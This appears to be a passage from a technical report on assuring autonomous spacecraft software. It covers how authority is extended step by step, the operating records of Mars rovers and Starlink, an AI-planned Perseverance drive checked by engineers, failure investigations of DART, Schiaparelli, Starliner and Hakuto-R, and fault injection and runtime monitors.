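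AstroForge's announced plan has no equivalent of the stage in which people approve each action. The company could add one by letting Solo control part of DeepSpace-2's cruise while operators watch. It could also keep the ability to send commands to Autonomy-1 but try not to use it, which would preserve the fallback and the claim of autonomy.

### Short runs and claims to be first

Stewart and colleagues at NRL call the Astrobee flight the first, to their knowledge, to control a free-flying robot in space with reinforcement learning. *LeLaR* claims the first AI-based controller to orient a spacecraft in orbit, and describes earlier work as confined to simulations and laboratories. Both claims can be true if a robot flying indoors isn't a spacecraft and "AI" means a trained network. The second condition is needed because Remote Agent planned some of Deep Space One's turns in 1999. On its page,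 AstroForge calls DeepSpace-2 the first commercial spacecraft to "rendezvous" with an asteroid, but also describes the mission as a flyby, which normally means passing without stopping.

The neural network pointing test that AFRL announced in 2026 is more valuable for assurance because it came second. It used a different satellite and a different kind of command from LeLaR's, which adds evidence that success did not depend on one team's hardware. LeLaR did not inject faults in flight. Its network faced a fault only because the satellite's wheels misbehaved, so nobody chose how severe the fault would be or when it would occur.

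Glen Henshaw of NRL told GovCIO Media that showing a technique works lets the spacecraft community use it more widely. Flight experience deserves extra weight because it can reveal problems that nobody modelled. But a few minutes of success can also lead people to trust a technique more than the number of runs justifies. The longest run among these experiments lasted 24 hours, whereas NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite chose many of its own observations for more than a decade.

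## Operating records and the gradual extension of authority

Over years of regular service, software makes far more decisions than any test programme could test. But operators rarely give new software full authority at the start, so its operating record often covers only part of its job.

### From recommending to acting

Operators can extend authority in four steps, each of which produces a different kind of evidence.

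| Step | What the software may do | What the record measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend only | Work on live data while people decide as before | How often it disagrees with the operators |
| Act with approval | Propose actions that a person accepts or refuses | How often people refuse or correct it |
| Act within limits | Act alone, but only in ways that people have cleared in advance | The results of its actions inside those limits |
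| Act routinely | Act alone in normal service, with review afterwards | Long-run results, including some rare conditions |

In shadow mode, a strict form of the first step, recommendations go into a log that operators don't see while they work. An operator who sees a recommendation may simply follow it, and then their agreement isn't independent evidence.

A program's high rate of agreement with operators can be misleading. If a satellite should carry on with its plan in 950 decisions out of 1,000, a program that always recommended carrying on would agree with perfect operators 95 per cent of the time but miss all 50 cases that called for a change. Engineers also need to judge each disagreement on its merits, because sometimes the operator is wrong.

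Shadow mode suits decisions that stand alone, such as which rock to photograph. It is much weaker for steering, because after the first disagreement all the data come from the path the operators chose. AFRL's guardrails had the same problem.

While a person approves each plan, the operating record reflects the combined performance of the software and the approver. Someone who has accepted 200 good plans in a row will probably check the next one less carefully. A team could measure this by occasionally adding a plan with a known fault to the queue. If approvers catch 60 per cent of the faulty plans, the software will have to be reliable enough to allow for the 40 per cent they miss.

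Teams should decide in advance what operating record would justify giving the software more authority and what event would return it to the previous level, because authority can only grow if there is no rule for reducing it.

### Extended missions

Like Opportunity when it received AEGIS, NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite got its autonomous software after its main mission, when its owners could accept more risk. NASA launched it in November 2000 for a one-year mission to test new instruments, but it kept working long afterwards. A team led by JPL then gave it the Autonomous Sciencecraft software, which analysed images on board, planned new observations and carried them out.

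The team began in March 2003 by having the software look for clouds in images. That summer, the satellite carried out commands that the planning program had generated on the ground, where people could inspect them. In October the software took a calibration image and sent it to Earth without help. It started taking science images in January 2004, and a few months later it was using what it found in one image to choose the next, for example by returning to an active volcano. By the end of 2004 the satellite normally worked this way, and it continued to do so until NASA retired it in March 2017.

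The software went from cloud detection to routine use in about 20 months and stayed in routine use for more than 12 years. It ran on the data recorder's processor rather than the one that flew the satellite, and its commands passed through the ordinary flight software. A poor choice usually meant losing a picture. The record is therefore strong evidence about planning observations but weak evidence about decisions that could lose a satellite.

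A spacecraft's age matters less than how much its mission still stands to lose, which may increase over time. Engineers designed Perseverance to drive up to 20 kilometres, but *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team has since had to prepare it for more than another decade of work, to support a possible return of its rock samples to Earth. Those samples have made the rover harder to replace than it was when it landed.

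### AEGIS on three rovers

On Opportunity, AEGIS chose rocks to photograph. On Curiosity it aims ChemCam, an instrument that fires a laser at a rock and works out the rock's composition from the light given off. It usually works just after a drive, before anyone on Earth has seen the new site:

1. The rover takes a picture with its navigation camera.
2. AEGIS finds possible targets in the picture, such as pieces of exposed rock.
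3. It discards those that don't fit the criteria set by scientists and ranks the rest.
4. It points ChemCam at the best target and takes the measurement.

AEGIS can also correct the aim when people choose the target. This helps with features such as narrow mineral veins, which are easy to miss from several metres away.

Curiosity's scientists have used the AEGIS targeting software routinely since May 2016. According to JPL's *Laser Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science*, they used it 54 times in the first year, on almost every drive that left enough power. Government Executive (2017) reports that AEGIS chose suitable targets with 93 per cent accuracy between May 2016 and April 2017. That figure needs a baseline, because any choice would be right if every rock in view were suitable. *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017), the developers' paper, gives the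 expected score without intelligent targeting as about 24 per cent, so most of the accuracy came from the software's targeting.

If each of the 54 uses counts as one choice, about four missed. That is compatible with a true accuracy between about 82 and 98 per cent, which is ample for a task where the alternative is often no measurement.

The score measures agreement with the scientists' stated preferences, not scientific value. AEGIS can't recognise an important rock of a kind that nobody described to it, and its record doesn't show how many such rocks it has passed over. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes a similar point about PIXL, an instrument on Perseverance that spends longer on spots that look interesting. Spending longer on the chosen spots doesn't test the others. Scientists could estimate what AEGIS misses by sometimes aiming the laser at a randomly chosen rock.

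Even with AEGIS on Curiosity, scientists discussing images on Earth still choose most of ChemCam's targets, according to JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars*. NASA later put AEGIS on Perseverance, which has a different laser instrument and is exploring a different crater. Curiosity's record was a good reason to expect it to work there, but the 93 per cent figure applies only to Curiosity.

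### How much of the driving Perseverance does itself

Perseverance's self-driving software, AutoNav, photographs the ground ahead in stereo, builds a map of rocks and slopes, and finds a way around them. People still choose the general route and set waypoints, usually no more than about 120 metres apart. AutoNav detects hazards only from the shape of the ground, so NASA planners mark sand traps on the rover's map as keep-out zones. They can also draw keep-in zones, which AutoNav's routes must stay inside.

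By 11 October 2026 the rover had driven 45.22 kilometres, passing Opportunity's record for distance on another world. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* reports that it relied on AutoNav for about 90 per cent of this distance. The mission's own engineers count more carefully. Maimone and colleagues break down the first 42.3 kilometres, to December 2025:

| Who chooses the path | Share of distance | Average speed |
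|---|---|---|
| The rover, steering around hazards | 75.3% | 93 m per hour |
| People, but the rover stops if it sees a hazard | 0.6% | 91 m per hour |
| People, and the rover doesn't act on hazards it maps | 23.4% | 82 m per hour |

The 90 per cent figure includes some driving from the bottom row. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) counts a drive as autonomous if the rover mapped the terrain, even when it ignored the map and followed a path from Earth. Drives that followed a path from Earth in this way made up 15.3 per cent of the distance up to September 2024. Like shadow mode, they provide evidence about AutoNav's mapping but not its choice of path, so 75 per cent is the right figure for a case that the rover can steer itself. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues,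 2023) was more precise, describing AutoNav as having evaluated 88 per cent of the first 17.7 kilometres.

The speeds help explain why the team delegates so much, but they don't show that the rover drives better than people do, because people tend to take over on difficult ground. Earlier rovers slowed down by a factor of four to ten when they drove autonomously, and operators used the mode for less than 7 per cent of the distance. Perseverance has a second computer and a special chip for processing images, so it loses almost no time by driving itself. How much operators use an autonomous system is therefore a poor measure of how much they trust it, since their use also depends on how much the system slows the work.

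### Why the drives stopped

In March and April 2022, the team sent Perseverance quickly to an ancient river delta. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023), in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, report that the rover covered 5,063 metres in 31 Martian days and that its software planned 94.8 per cent of the distance. The team had planned 27 drives.

| Result | Drives |
|---|---|
| Ran to the planned end | 22 |
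| Stopped because the software found no safe path | 1 |
| Interrupted when a software bug reset the computer | 1 |
| Never started because of faults on board | 2 |
| Never sent because of a problem with a tool on the ground | 1 |

The rover stopped while heading for a gap between two craters because it could not find a path. Its estimate of its own position becomes less certain as it drives, and after 470 metres the uncertainty was too large to rule out entering the keep-out zones on either side. The planners had expected this, and stopping was the right decision. The software reset, however, was a failure, caused by a bug that nobody had found during more than a year on Mars.

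An automatic count of faults would have mixed normal stops with failures. Verma and colleagues explain that nearly every AutoNav drive ends in a "fault" because the rover keeps going until its time runs out, and they treat most stops for lack of a path as normal. A useful failure rate would count collisions, wheels stuck in sand and unnecessary stops separately.

The team also extended the rover's authority during the journey. A single-sol drive started from a position that people had just seen in new images, but a weekend plan could cover three sols. In the most ambitious arrangement, planners added waypoints to a drive before they knew where the previous one had ended, and the rover covered 699.9 metres in three sols this way. An analyst still reviewed the latest available data before each planning shift and decided whether it was safe to continue, although for these extended drives that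 meant judging an earlier drive.

The delta was 2.4 kilometres away in a straight line, but the team took a 4.8-kilometre route around a region of sand and rocky outcrops, partly because AutoNav had already handled ground like that on the longer route. This was sensible planning, but it means the 94.8 per cent comes from ground chosen partly to suit the software.

### New terrain and new software

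Mark Maimone, a leader of Perseverance's robotic operations, warned in *Autonomous systems help NASA's Perseverance do more science on Mars* (2023) that the terrain ahead would "throw a few curveballs at us and AutoNav". The following year the rover reached ground so rough that AutoNav, with its cautious settings, couldn't find a way through, and people guided the rover manually for two months. AutoNav did no damage, but its earlier success had not shown that it could make progress on such rough ground.

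Ground can also look familiar but behave differently. In autumn 2024 the rover started up a slope of 15 to 20 degrees that resembled soil it and Curiosity had driven on before. The planners had used the ground's appearance to decide which past drives were relevant, but the surface turned out to be much looser, and many drives ended early because the wheels slipped too much.

A few weeks later the rover crossed 75 metres of firm but almost featureless ground. It measures its movement partly by tracking details in successive images, a method called visual odometry, which has worked 99.83 per cent of the time over the whole mission. The method failed 34 times on this stretch, which was 42 per cent of all its failures up to December 2025. These figures imply about 81 failures in roughly 48,000 attempts, or a little over one attempt per metre. At that rate, the rover would have made about 85 attempts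 on this stretch, of which about two in five failed, compared with about one in 1,000 elsewhere.

The sample-size formula for simulations assumes that runs are independent samples of the relevant conditions, but consecutive metres of Martian ground are not independent. Forty kilometres of driving may cover only a few dozen kinds of terrain, and a team would learn more from a table of results by terrain than from a single average.

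Changes to the rover also weaken the record. Its steering motors had begun to brake suddenly, which can damage them, and engineers limit each motor to five such events over the mission. One motor had three within 156 sols. The team changed nine settings to prevent this, but the changes later caused steering motors to draw too much current on easy ground, and the team had to adjust another setting to stop it. Thousands of metres of earlier driving could not have revealed this problem, because the old settings didn't cause it.

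Maimone recently said that Perseverance is "a better driver than the one that landed", and its newest software is designed to steer less and roll more. If he is right, the 45 kilometres were covered by several software versions that drive differently. Some evidence from earlier versions still applies to the newest one, such as how the cameras behave in dust, but only the distance driven since the update tests its new ways of choosing a path.

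Ground tests can also provide evidence about conditions that the operating record does not yet cover. The rover's wheel motors had passed tests equal to 40 kilometres of driving. Before the rover exceeded that distance, engineers retested motors on Earth to the equivalent of 150 kilometres so that it could travel up to 100. Its good condition at 40 kilometres would have shown little about wear at 80.

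### Starlink's avoidance manoeuvres

SpaceX's Starlink satellites use onboard software to avoid collisions without waiting for an operator. The company reports the number of manoeuvres to the US Federal Communications Commission every six months. It reported 25,299 for the half-year to May 2023 and 144,404 for the half-year to May 2025.

Neither manoeuvre count measures how safe the satellites are, because a manoeuvre is a response to a warning. The count depends on the number of satellites, how crowded their orbits are and the level of risk at which they manoeuvre. The fleet roughly doubled between the two reports, and SpaceX lowered the collision probability that triggers a manoeuvre from one in 100,000 to below one in a million. A lower threshold produces more manoeuvres, so the count can rise even as the risk from each encounter falls.

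If every manoeuvre in the earlier period avoided a collision risk of one in 100,000, together they would have prevented about 0.25 collisions. At a risk of one in a million each, the 144,404 later manoeuvres would have prevented about 0.14. These are rough minimums, since some encounters were certainly more dangerous, but they show why a record without collisions isn't strong evidence that the software works. If the total risk in the earlier period was only 0.25 collisions, there was a 78 per cent chance that none would have happened even if no satellite had moved.

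A failure would be a dangerous encounter that the software missed, or a manoeuvre that created a new danger. Counting failures would require records of every close approach, including those in which the satellite did nothing, and of how well the predictions matched the measured distances. Some failures also involve people. In September 2019, ESA moved its Aeolus satellite out of the way of a Starlink satellite. SpaceX said that a bug in its paging system had kept its operator from seeing that the estimated risk had risen. A count of Starlink manoeuvres would not have included this encounter, because the Starlink satellite didn't move.

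### Checking each output

An operator can also use software that has hardly any record, provided that somebody checks each result before it takes effect. The checker has to judge only whether that particular result is good, while qualification requires judging whether the system will produce good results across the conditions it may meet.

JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude, a generative AI model, planned the rover's drives of 8 and 10 December 2025. The model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and drew a route with waypoints. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

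The model ran on Earth and had no authority over the rover, so in the four-step scheme it was acting with approval. AutoNav still handled obstacles between the waypoints.

JPL and Anthropic differ on how much people contributed to the route. JPL says that the AI planned a safe route without input from human route planners, using the same images and data as they do. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says that JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Ground-level images that the model had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side of one narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more finely. Anthropic's account is probably more reliable, because it is more detailed and the company had little reason to play down its model's part.

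The simulation could show whether the commands were compatible with the flight software and where they should take the rover, but it couldn't warn of sand missing from its map. At the corridor, people with better images improved the plan. The figure of 500,000 is the amount of data engineers examined for these drives, not the number of tests the model passed.

Two successful drives would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the model's success rate is at least about 22 per cent. The checks gave much stronger evidence about those two drives, enough for the team to send the commands. If the team continues, it should record every correction and how serious the consequences would have been without it. A record of a hundred plans with a few cosmetic corrections would be a reasonable case for lighter review, but not a record that included a plan that would have stranded the rover.

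Perseverance also has an onboard output check. To work out where it is on a map made from orbit, the rover uses a fast commercial processor that isn't hardened against radiation. Maimone and colleagues found at least 46 unreliable bits in its memory. The software avoids the known bad areas, runs the calculation more than once, and accepts an answer only if two runs agree to within set limits, normally about 10 centimetres. On 2 February 2026 the first run failed on a memory error and the next two gave identical answers, so the rover updated its position. The check is good at catching random memory errors, but it can't catch a mistake in the method, because both runs would make the same one.

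Checking outputs works when there is time for it and when checking is easier than producing the answer. A rover can wait overnight while engineers check its route, but a lander cannot pause its descent for review. Anthropic reports that engineers expect the model to halve route-planning time, but some of that gain would disappear if they had to study every plan as closely as the first two. If they study later plans less closely, they are relying on the model's record, which so far is very short.

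## Accident investigations: which tests were missing

After a failure, investigators can start from the known fault and work back to the test that would have exposed it. Four failures between 2005 and 2023 were investigated in enough detail to do this. In each case, the spacecraft carried out its software's commands, but the software was using the wrong position, orientation, time or altitude.

### DART's velocity error

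NASA launched DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) on 15 April 2005. The spacecraft, unrelated to the DART that struck an asteroid in 2022, had to approach a small military satellite, MUBLCOM, and manoeuvre around it during a 24-hour mission. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, its designers gave it no way to receive commands because they felt this suited a demonstration of autonomy. Controllers therefore could not intervene when they saw it using too much fuel.

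DART's navigation software predicted the spacecraft's position and speed and compared the predictions with measurements. When they differed too much, it discarded its estimate and started again from the readings of a GPS receiver. The receiver's velocity reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, so each restart introduced a new error. That error grew until the next restart about three minutes later, and the thrusters kept firing to correct course errors that did not exist.

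The harm done by a wrong velocity depends on the gain, the weight that the software gives to new measurements. Consider a simplified filter that corrects only position, once a second, by a fraction K of the gap between prediction and measurement. The velocity error adds 0.6 metres to the gap every second. The gap stops growing when the correction is equally large:

K × gap = 0.6, so gap = 0.6 / K

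The gap settles at 6 metres when the gain K is 0.1, but grows towards 60 metres when K is 0.01. If the software restarts whenever the gap reaches 30 metres, only the filter with the lower gain restarts, and it keeps restarting. DART's filter was more complicated, but its engineers had lowered the gain late in development. Investigators later showed that the original setting would have ended the cycle of restarts.

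The navigation errors also led to a collision. DART's optical sensor at first measured only the direction to MUBLCOM. To start measuring distance with it, the spacecraft had to pass through a sphere of 6.3 metres radius, 200 metres behind the satellite. It missed the sphere by less than 2 metres and continued towards MUBLCOM with an accurate direction but no accurate distance. Its collision avoidance function started 83 seconds before impact but relied on the same faulty navigation estimate. At impact, DART was approaching at 1.5 metres per second, but its software calculated that MUBLCOM was 130 metres away and that the two were separating. MUBLCOM survived, but DART met none of its 14 objectives for close operations.

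The team ran simulations and hardware-in-the-loop tests before launch, but the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly. The real receiver had a known velocity error, which nobody fixed or added to the model because most of the team believed that the software ignored the receiver's velocity. A poorly documented change to the restart logic had brought that measurement into use. Engineers also found a missing unit conversion in another simulation model after most of the hardware tests were over. They lowered the gain based on results from the corrected model, but schedule pressure kept them from testing the new setting on flight hardware and software.

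NASA concluded that adequate testing after the gain change would have revealed the problem. That is probably right if the test had included the real receiver or its measured error. The old simulator supplied an error-free velocity, so the software would probably have passed a re-test there. It would have been simpler to test at the limit of the requirements, which allowed the measured velocity to be wrong by up to 2 metres per second in either direction. The software failed with less than a third of that error. Testing errors from −2 to 2 metres per second in steps of 0.5 would take nine runs.

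The DART investigators recommended that engineers validate simulation models as rigorously as flight software, and that failure analyses cover components that degrade as well as those that stop working. They also recommended that managers review a mission's risk classification when its importance changes. DART began as a $47 million high-risk demonstration and ended as a $110 million showcase for NASA's exploration plans. By then NASA was much less willing to accept failure, but the design still could not tolerate a single fault.

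### Schiaparelli's motion sensor

ESA's Schiaparelli lander was a rehearsal for a later Mars mission. During its descent on 19 October 2016, its software decided when to drop the parachute and when to start and stop the engines. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, sets out the findings of the inquiry board that he chaired as ESA's Inspector General:

1. The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander swung faster than its motion sensor could measure.
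2. The sensor raised a flag to mark the overload. While the flag stayed up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the highest measurable rate. It was really swinging back and forth.
3. The estimated orientation ended up about 165 degrees wrong, which meant the lander was nearly upside down as far as the software was concerned.
4. The radar measured the distance to the ground correctly, but the software used the wrong orientation to convert that distance into altitude. Since the cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, a distance of 3.7 kilometres became an altitude of about −3.6 kilometres.
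5. A check found that the radar and the motion sensor disagreed. After five seconds the software used the radar anyway, because the lander could not land without it.
6. The negative altitude met the conditions for dropping the parachute and then for switching off the engines, which had fired for three seconds. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and struck the ground at roughly 150 metres per second.

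ESA's contractors had simulated the whole landing many times with random variations, and had run the flight software on a bench with flight-like electronics. The parachute model in the simulations left out the rapid changes in canopy area that follow a supersonic opening. On the bench, engineers could check the motion sensor's wiring and the signs of its readings, but they could not make it respond to the simulated motion. One simulated landing had produced a rotation rate above 150 degrees per second. Nobody explored worse combinations of conditions around that case, because the expected rates seemed safely below the sensor's limit. When NASA's engineers ran their own parachute model after the crash, many simulated landings exceeded the limit.

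Even so, the overload should have been harmless if the flag lasted 15 milliseconds, as the team believed. If the sensor's limit were 200 degrees per second, a flag of that length would cause an error of about 3 degrees, while an error of 165 degrees would need about 0.8 seconds. Nobody measured the flag's duration when accepting the sensor or tested the sensor under overload afterwards. Spinning it past its limit on a turntable would have shown how long the flag lasted, well before any landing rehearsal. More landing simulations would not have helped, because they used the same wrong duration and gentle parachute motion. The project had also cancelled a high-altitude drop test, but the board judged that a subsonic drop could not have revealed how the parachute behaved at supersonic speed.

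One of the board's 16 recommendations calls for onboard checks that the software's estimates are plausible. Flight software should reject a negative altitude, or a drop from 3.7 kilometres to below ground within a second. Where the physics of a parachute is too complex to model well, engineers should also apply a crude oscillating force to the simulated lander and check that the software still works. The force can be inaccurate as long as it is harsh enough to find the point at which the software fails.

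### Starliner's clock

Boeing's Starliner, a capsule built to carry crews to the International Space Station, first flew on 20 December 2019, without a crew. After separating from its Atlas V rocket, the capsule had to start an engine burn by itself at a time set by its onboard clock. Starliner had copied the time from the rocket nearly 11 hours before launch, according to NASA's *Boeing’s Starliner Makes Progress Ahead of Flight Test with Astronauts*. NASA explains that the rocket doesn't set its own clock correctly until the final countdown. Starliner therefore missed the burn that should have put it on course for the station. Controllers stepped in despite an intermittent radio link, and the capsule landed two days later without docking.

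The missed burn prompted engineers to search the rest of the software while Starliner was still in orbit. They found another coding error, in the instructions for discarding the service module before re-entry, and corrected it before it could drive the module into the capsule.

Before Starliner's flight, Boeing sent electronics loaded with the flight software to the rocket's manufacturer and simulated the launch, according to Aerospace America's *Complete findings from NASA-Boeing review coming next week*. Boeing ended the run when the capsule separated and tested the rest of the mission in separate pieces. John Mulholland, who managed the programme for Boeing, said that continuing the run until the burn would have shown that Starliner would miss it.

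Testing a flight in pieces hides faults like Starliner's clock error because testers set the starting conditions for each piece. If they start a run after separation and give the capsule the correct time, everything that follows can work correctly. DART and Schiaparelli failed in conditions that their simulations represented wrongly, but a simulation of a normal flight would have exposed Starliner's fault if it had run long enough and the simulated rocket had kept time like the real one.

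GeekWire reports that the independent reviewers found 49 gaps in Boeing's software testing. Their final list had 80 recommendations, which *CST-100 Update* (2020) divides as follows.

| Subject | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Process and operations | 35 |
| Testing and simulation | 21 |
| Requirements | 10 |
| Software | 7 |
| Knowledge and hardware changes | 7 |

Fixing the code was a small part of the work that followed Starliner's 2019 flight. Before every later flight, Boeing also had to complete a "run for record", an end-to-end test with as much flight hardware as possible. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) reports that Boeing had not run an end-to-end test before the 2019 flight.

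Boeing and NASA had closed all 80 actions from the Starliner review by June 2021, according to AIAA's *NASA, Boeing Close Out All Actions from Starliner Review* (2021). But on its first crewed flight, in 2024, Starliner lost some control before docking, and NASA later placed the flight in its most serious category of mishap. Actions drawn from one flight can only address weaknesses found during that flight or the review after it.

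### Hakuto-R and the crater rim

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its first Hakuto-R spacecraft on the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. Software controlled the descent from an altitude of about 100 kilometres. ispace (2023) reports that the descent went as expected until the lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres. The altitude measured by the laser rangefinder rose sharply, so the software classified the rangefinder as faulty and from then on used its own altitude estimate instead.

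The rangefinder's reading was correct. When the estimated altitude reached zero, the lander was still about 5 kilometres up, descending under control at less than 1 metre per second. At that speed it would have needed well over an hour to reach the ground. It ran out of fuel and fell, hitting the ground at more than 100 metres per second, according to SpaceNews. Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the company had designed the software to reject suspicious readings so that the lander could survive a broken sensor.

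ispace had run numerous landing simulations, but it changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021. The original site was a plain with few craters, and the new one lay inside Atlas Crater. The simulations did not adequately represent the ground along the new approach. Rerunning them over an elevation map of the new route, with the simulated rangefinder reading distances from that map, would very probably have exposed the fault. The Moon's surface was no surprise to anyone, so this was a failure to repeat a test rather than a gap in knowledge.

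The company promised better software and a wider range of simulations for its next two landers. Its second lander also crashed, in June 2025, after its rangefinder was late to return valid readings. Simulating the right terrain would not have tested for that problem.

### No single test would have caught all four

| Failure | A longer run with the existing models | Unusual sensor data | A re-test after a late change |
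|---|---|---|---|
| DART | No, the simulated receiver was perfect | Yes, with a velocity error inside the permitted range | Yes, with the real receiver or its measured error |
| Schiaparelli | No, the parachute and sensor models were wrong | Yes, with rotation beyond the sensor's limit | Investigators blamed no late change |
| Starliner | Yes, if the model of the rocket's clock was faithful | A wrong clock setting would have shown the danger, not the coding error | Investigators blamed no late change |
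| Hakuto-R | No, the terrain was inadequate | Yes, with a sudden 3-kilometre rise in altitude | Yes, over the new approach route |

Testing with unusual sensor data comes closest to covering every case, but the tests would have needed to include correct readings that looked wrong as well as sensor failures. Hakuto-R's filter would have passed a test of whether it ignored failed sensors, since ispace built it for that purpose. The lander crashed because the filter rejected a correct reading from a working sensor.

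When sensors and estimates disagreed, Schiaparelli's software accepted the radar but kept the wrong orientation, while Hakuto-R's rejected the rangefinder and kept the wrong altitude. A rule that always prefers the sensor, or always the estimate, will therefore fail in one case or the other. Testers can check for this by running each disagreement twice, once with a faulty sensor and once with a faulty estimate. Software that responds identically in both runs needs either another source of information or a safe way to wait. Both landers needed another source because neither could wait for long.

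### Fifty-five software failures

A larger collection of incidents shows the same pattern, in which the problem was wrong information rather than dead equipment. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* covers 55 cases from 1962 to 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly and caused a loss, a delay or a serious close call. Two NASA teams gathered the cases over two years. Of the 55, 31 involved spacecraft, 8 launch vehicles and 8 aircraft, and the rest came from missiles, medicine and commerce. Seven incidents killed people, and 19 destroyed a vehicle or caused a mission to fail.

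| Feature of the incident | Share of the 55 |
|---|---|
| Software gave a wrong output | 85% |
| Software stopped or gave no output | 15% |
| Error began in the code or its logic | 58% |
| Error began in stored data or settings | 16% |
| Error began with unexpected sensor input | 15% |
| Error began with a command or an operator | 11% |
| Extra code could have prevented the incident | 40% |
| Nobody could reasonably have foreseen the problem | 16% |
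| Traditional programming mistake | 16% |

The NASA Engineering and Safety Center's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023), a bulletin on the same incidents, gives 18 per cent for traditional programming mistakes, a difference of one case. Both figures are small. Most of the programs ran as written, but the programmers had written the wrong thing or left something out.

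Several of these categories depend on the teams' opinions about, for example, whether extra code would have prevented an incident and whether anyone could have foreseen it. Prokop acknowledges that these judgements are subjective and that it is much easier to name the missing code after an accident. The split between wrong output and silence is probably more reliable, since it is easier to establish what a program did than what its developers should have known.

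The 85 per cent figure covers only faults that escaped the tests of their time, not all software faults. Engineers notice a crash on the ground at once, so they probably repair a larger share of the faults that cause crashes than of those that produce wrong output before launch. Better tests need to target the faults that escaped.

### What to inject

Engineers often start fault injection by cutting power to a sensor, stopping a program or unplugging a cable, then checking that a backup takes over. These tests are worth doing, but they cover the easier problem, because a simple timer can detect when a component stops sending data. DART's failure analysis likewise covered a navigation component stopping completely but not one working badly.

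A more useful set of injected faults would be mainly believable wrong values. Testers could add a constant error to a velocity, keep an overload flag set for a second or start a clock several hours early. They could vary the size of each fault from harmless to absurd, because moderate faults may be the most dangerous. A velocity error of 50 metres per second might trip an alarm that one of 0.6 metres per second would not.

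Testers should also inject wrong outputs from the flight software itself, such as a command to stop the engines at 3.7 kilometres, and see whether anything else on board intervenes. Restarting the computer is a poor remedy for such faults. The bulletin's figures imply that a restart would have cleared about 2 per cent of the wrong-output cases, compared with 38 per cent of the silent ones. Passing a fault injection test by rebooting correctly is therefore little evidence that a spacecraft can handle wrong outputs, the more common kind of failure.

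Incidents that extra code could have prevented are harder to catch in testing. Tests built from written requirements cannot reveal a missing requirement, and code coverage measures only code that exists, so a landing program with no check for negative altitude can reach 100 per cent coverage without anyone noticing the omission. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center recommends having people from several disciplines devise off-nominal scenarios, and testing with real sensors for the full length of the mission if possible. A parachute engineer, for instance, might have asked what Schiaparelli's software would do during a violent swing, even if nobody on the software team did.

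### What investigations cannot show

Investigators have an advantage over the team before launch because they know which fault to look for. Scott Croomes, who led the DART investigation, said the mishap had no single cause and would not have happened if any one of several causes had been absent (SpaceNews, 2006). Each cause therefore looks decisive afterwards. Before launch, the receiver's velocity was one of a great many quantities in the simulation, and most of the team thought the software did not use it.

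Some conclusions are less vulnerable to hindsight bias because investigators tested them. The DART board reran pre-flight test data with the original gain, and the cycle of restarts ended. NASA's independent parachute model reproduced Schiaparelli's excessive rotation. Mulholland's statement about the longer Starliner test is also convincing, since the clock error would have affected every normal run. Claims about organisational causes, such as schedule pressure or inexperience, are harder to test because nobody can rerun a project with more time. NASA headquarters, for example, rejected the DART board's view that the type of contract was unsuitable for complex missions.

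The investigations vary in depth and independence. NASA withheld the full DART report because of export controls, ESA published an abbreviated version of its board's findings, and Boeing's complete list of recommendations is proprietary. ispace analysed its own crash and had an interest in finding fault with the software rather than the hardware, because it was about to fly the same model again. Its account is more credible because it accepted responsibility for the requirements behind the software. Leveson, an MIT specialist in system safety, found that several reports on earlier accidents blamed software without investigating how it was developed.

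Successful flights leave even less evidence, since they seldom lead to an investigation. Tolker-Nielsen writes that Schiaparelli would probably have landed if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, and that nobody would then have identified the other root causes. The parachute model would have been carried over to the next mission, with a successful landing as evidence for it. Starliner's service module error was found only because an unrelated error had already spoiled the flight. The public knows about the errors in Perseverance's atmosphere forecast because its team chose to publish a comparison.

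NASA investigates some near misses. It classed the 2019 Starliner flight as a "high visibility close call", a designation it had used about 24 times since 2004. That count leaves out problems that nobody noticed or that seemed minor at the time.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. Suppose that 10 missions out of 100 fail, and that 9 of those 10 had skipped an end-to-end test. If 45 of the 90 successful missions had also skipped it, the failure rate is 17 per cent without the test and 2 per cent with it. If 81 of the successful missions had skipped it, the rate is 10 per cent with or without the test, so the test made no visible difference. An investigation of the failures alone could not distinguish these cases, because 9 of the 10 failed missions skipped the test in both.

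Nobody has published a count of successful spacecraft missions that skipped software tests. Mulholland said that testing a mission in pieces was not unique to Boeing, so some missions have presumably done it and succeeded. Omitting the Starliner test was still a mistake, because the link between that test and the fault is clear. But a project with a limited budget cannot learn from accident reports how much safer it would become by adding an end-to-end run instead of, say, another month of fault injection. To answer that, the teams behind successful missions would have to publish which tests they skipped.

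## Monitors and backup controllers as a substitute for proof

Engineers use tests and proofs to show beforehand that a controller will behave correctly. In runtime assurance, a small onboard program instead checks each command and replaces or alters any that would break a safety limit. If this program can keep the spacecraft safe whatever the controller commands, engineers only have to prove the program correct, even if the controller is a neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

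Runtime assurance would also help with retraining, because a proof that never relied on the network's decisions still holds when those decisions change. Hobbs and colleagues expect in their 2026 framework that safety will depend heavily on checks of this kind if spacecraft ever train networks on board, with little time for tests.

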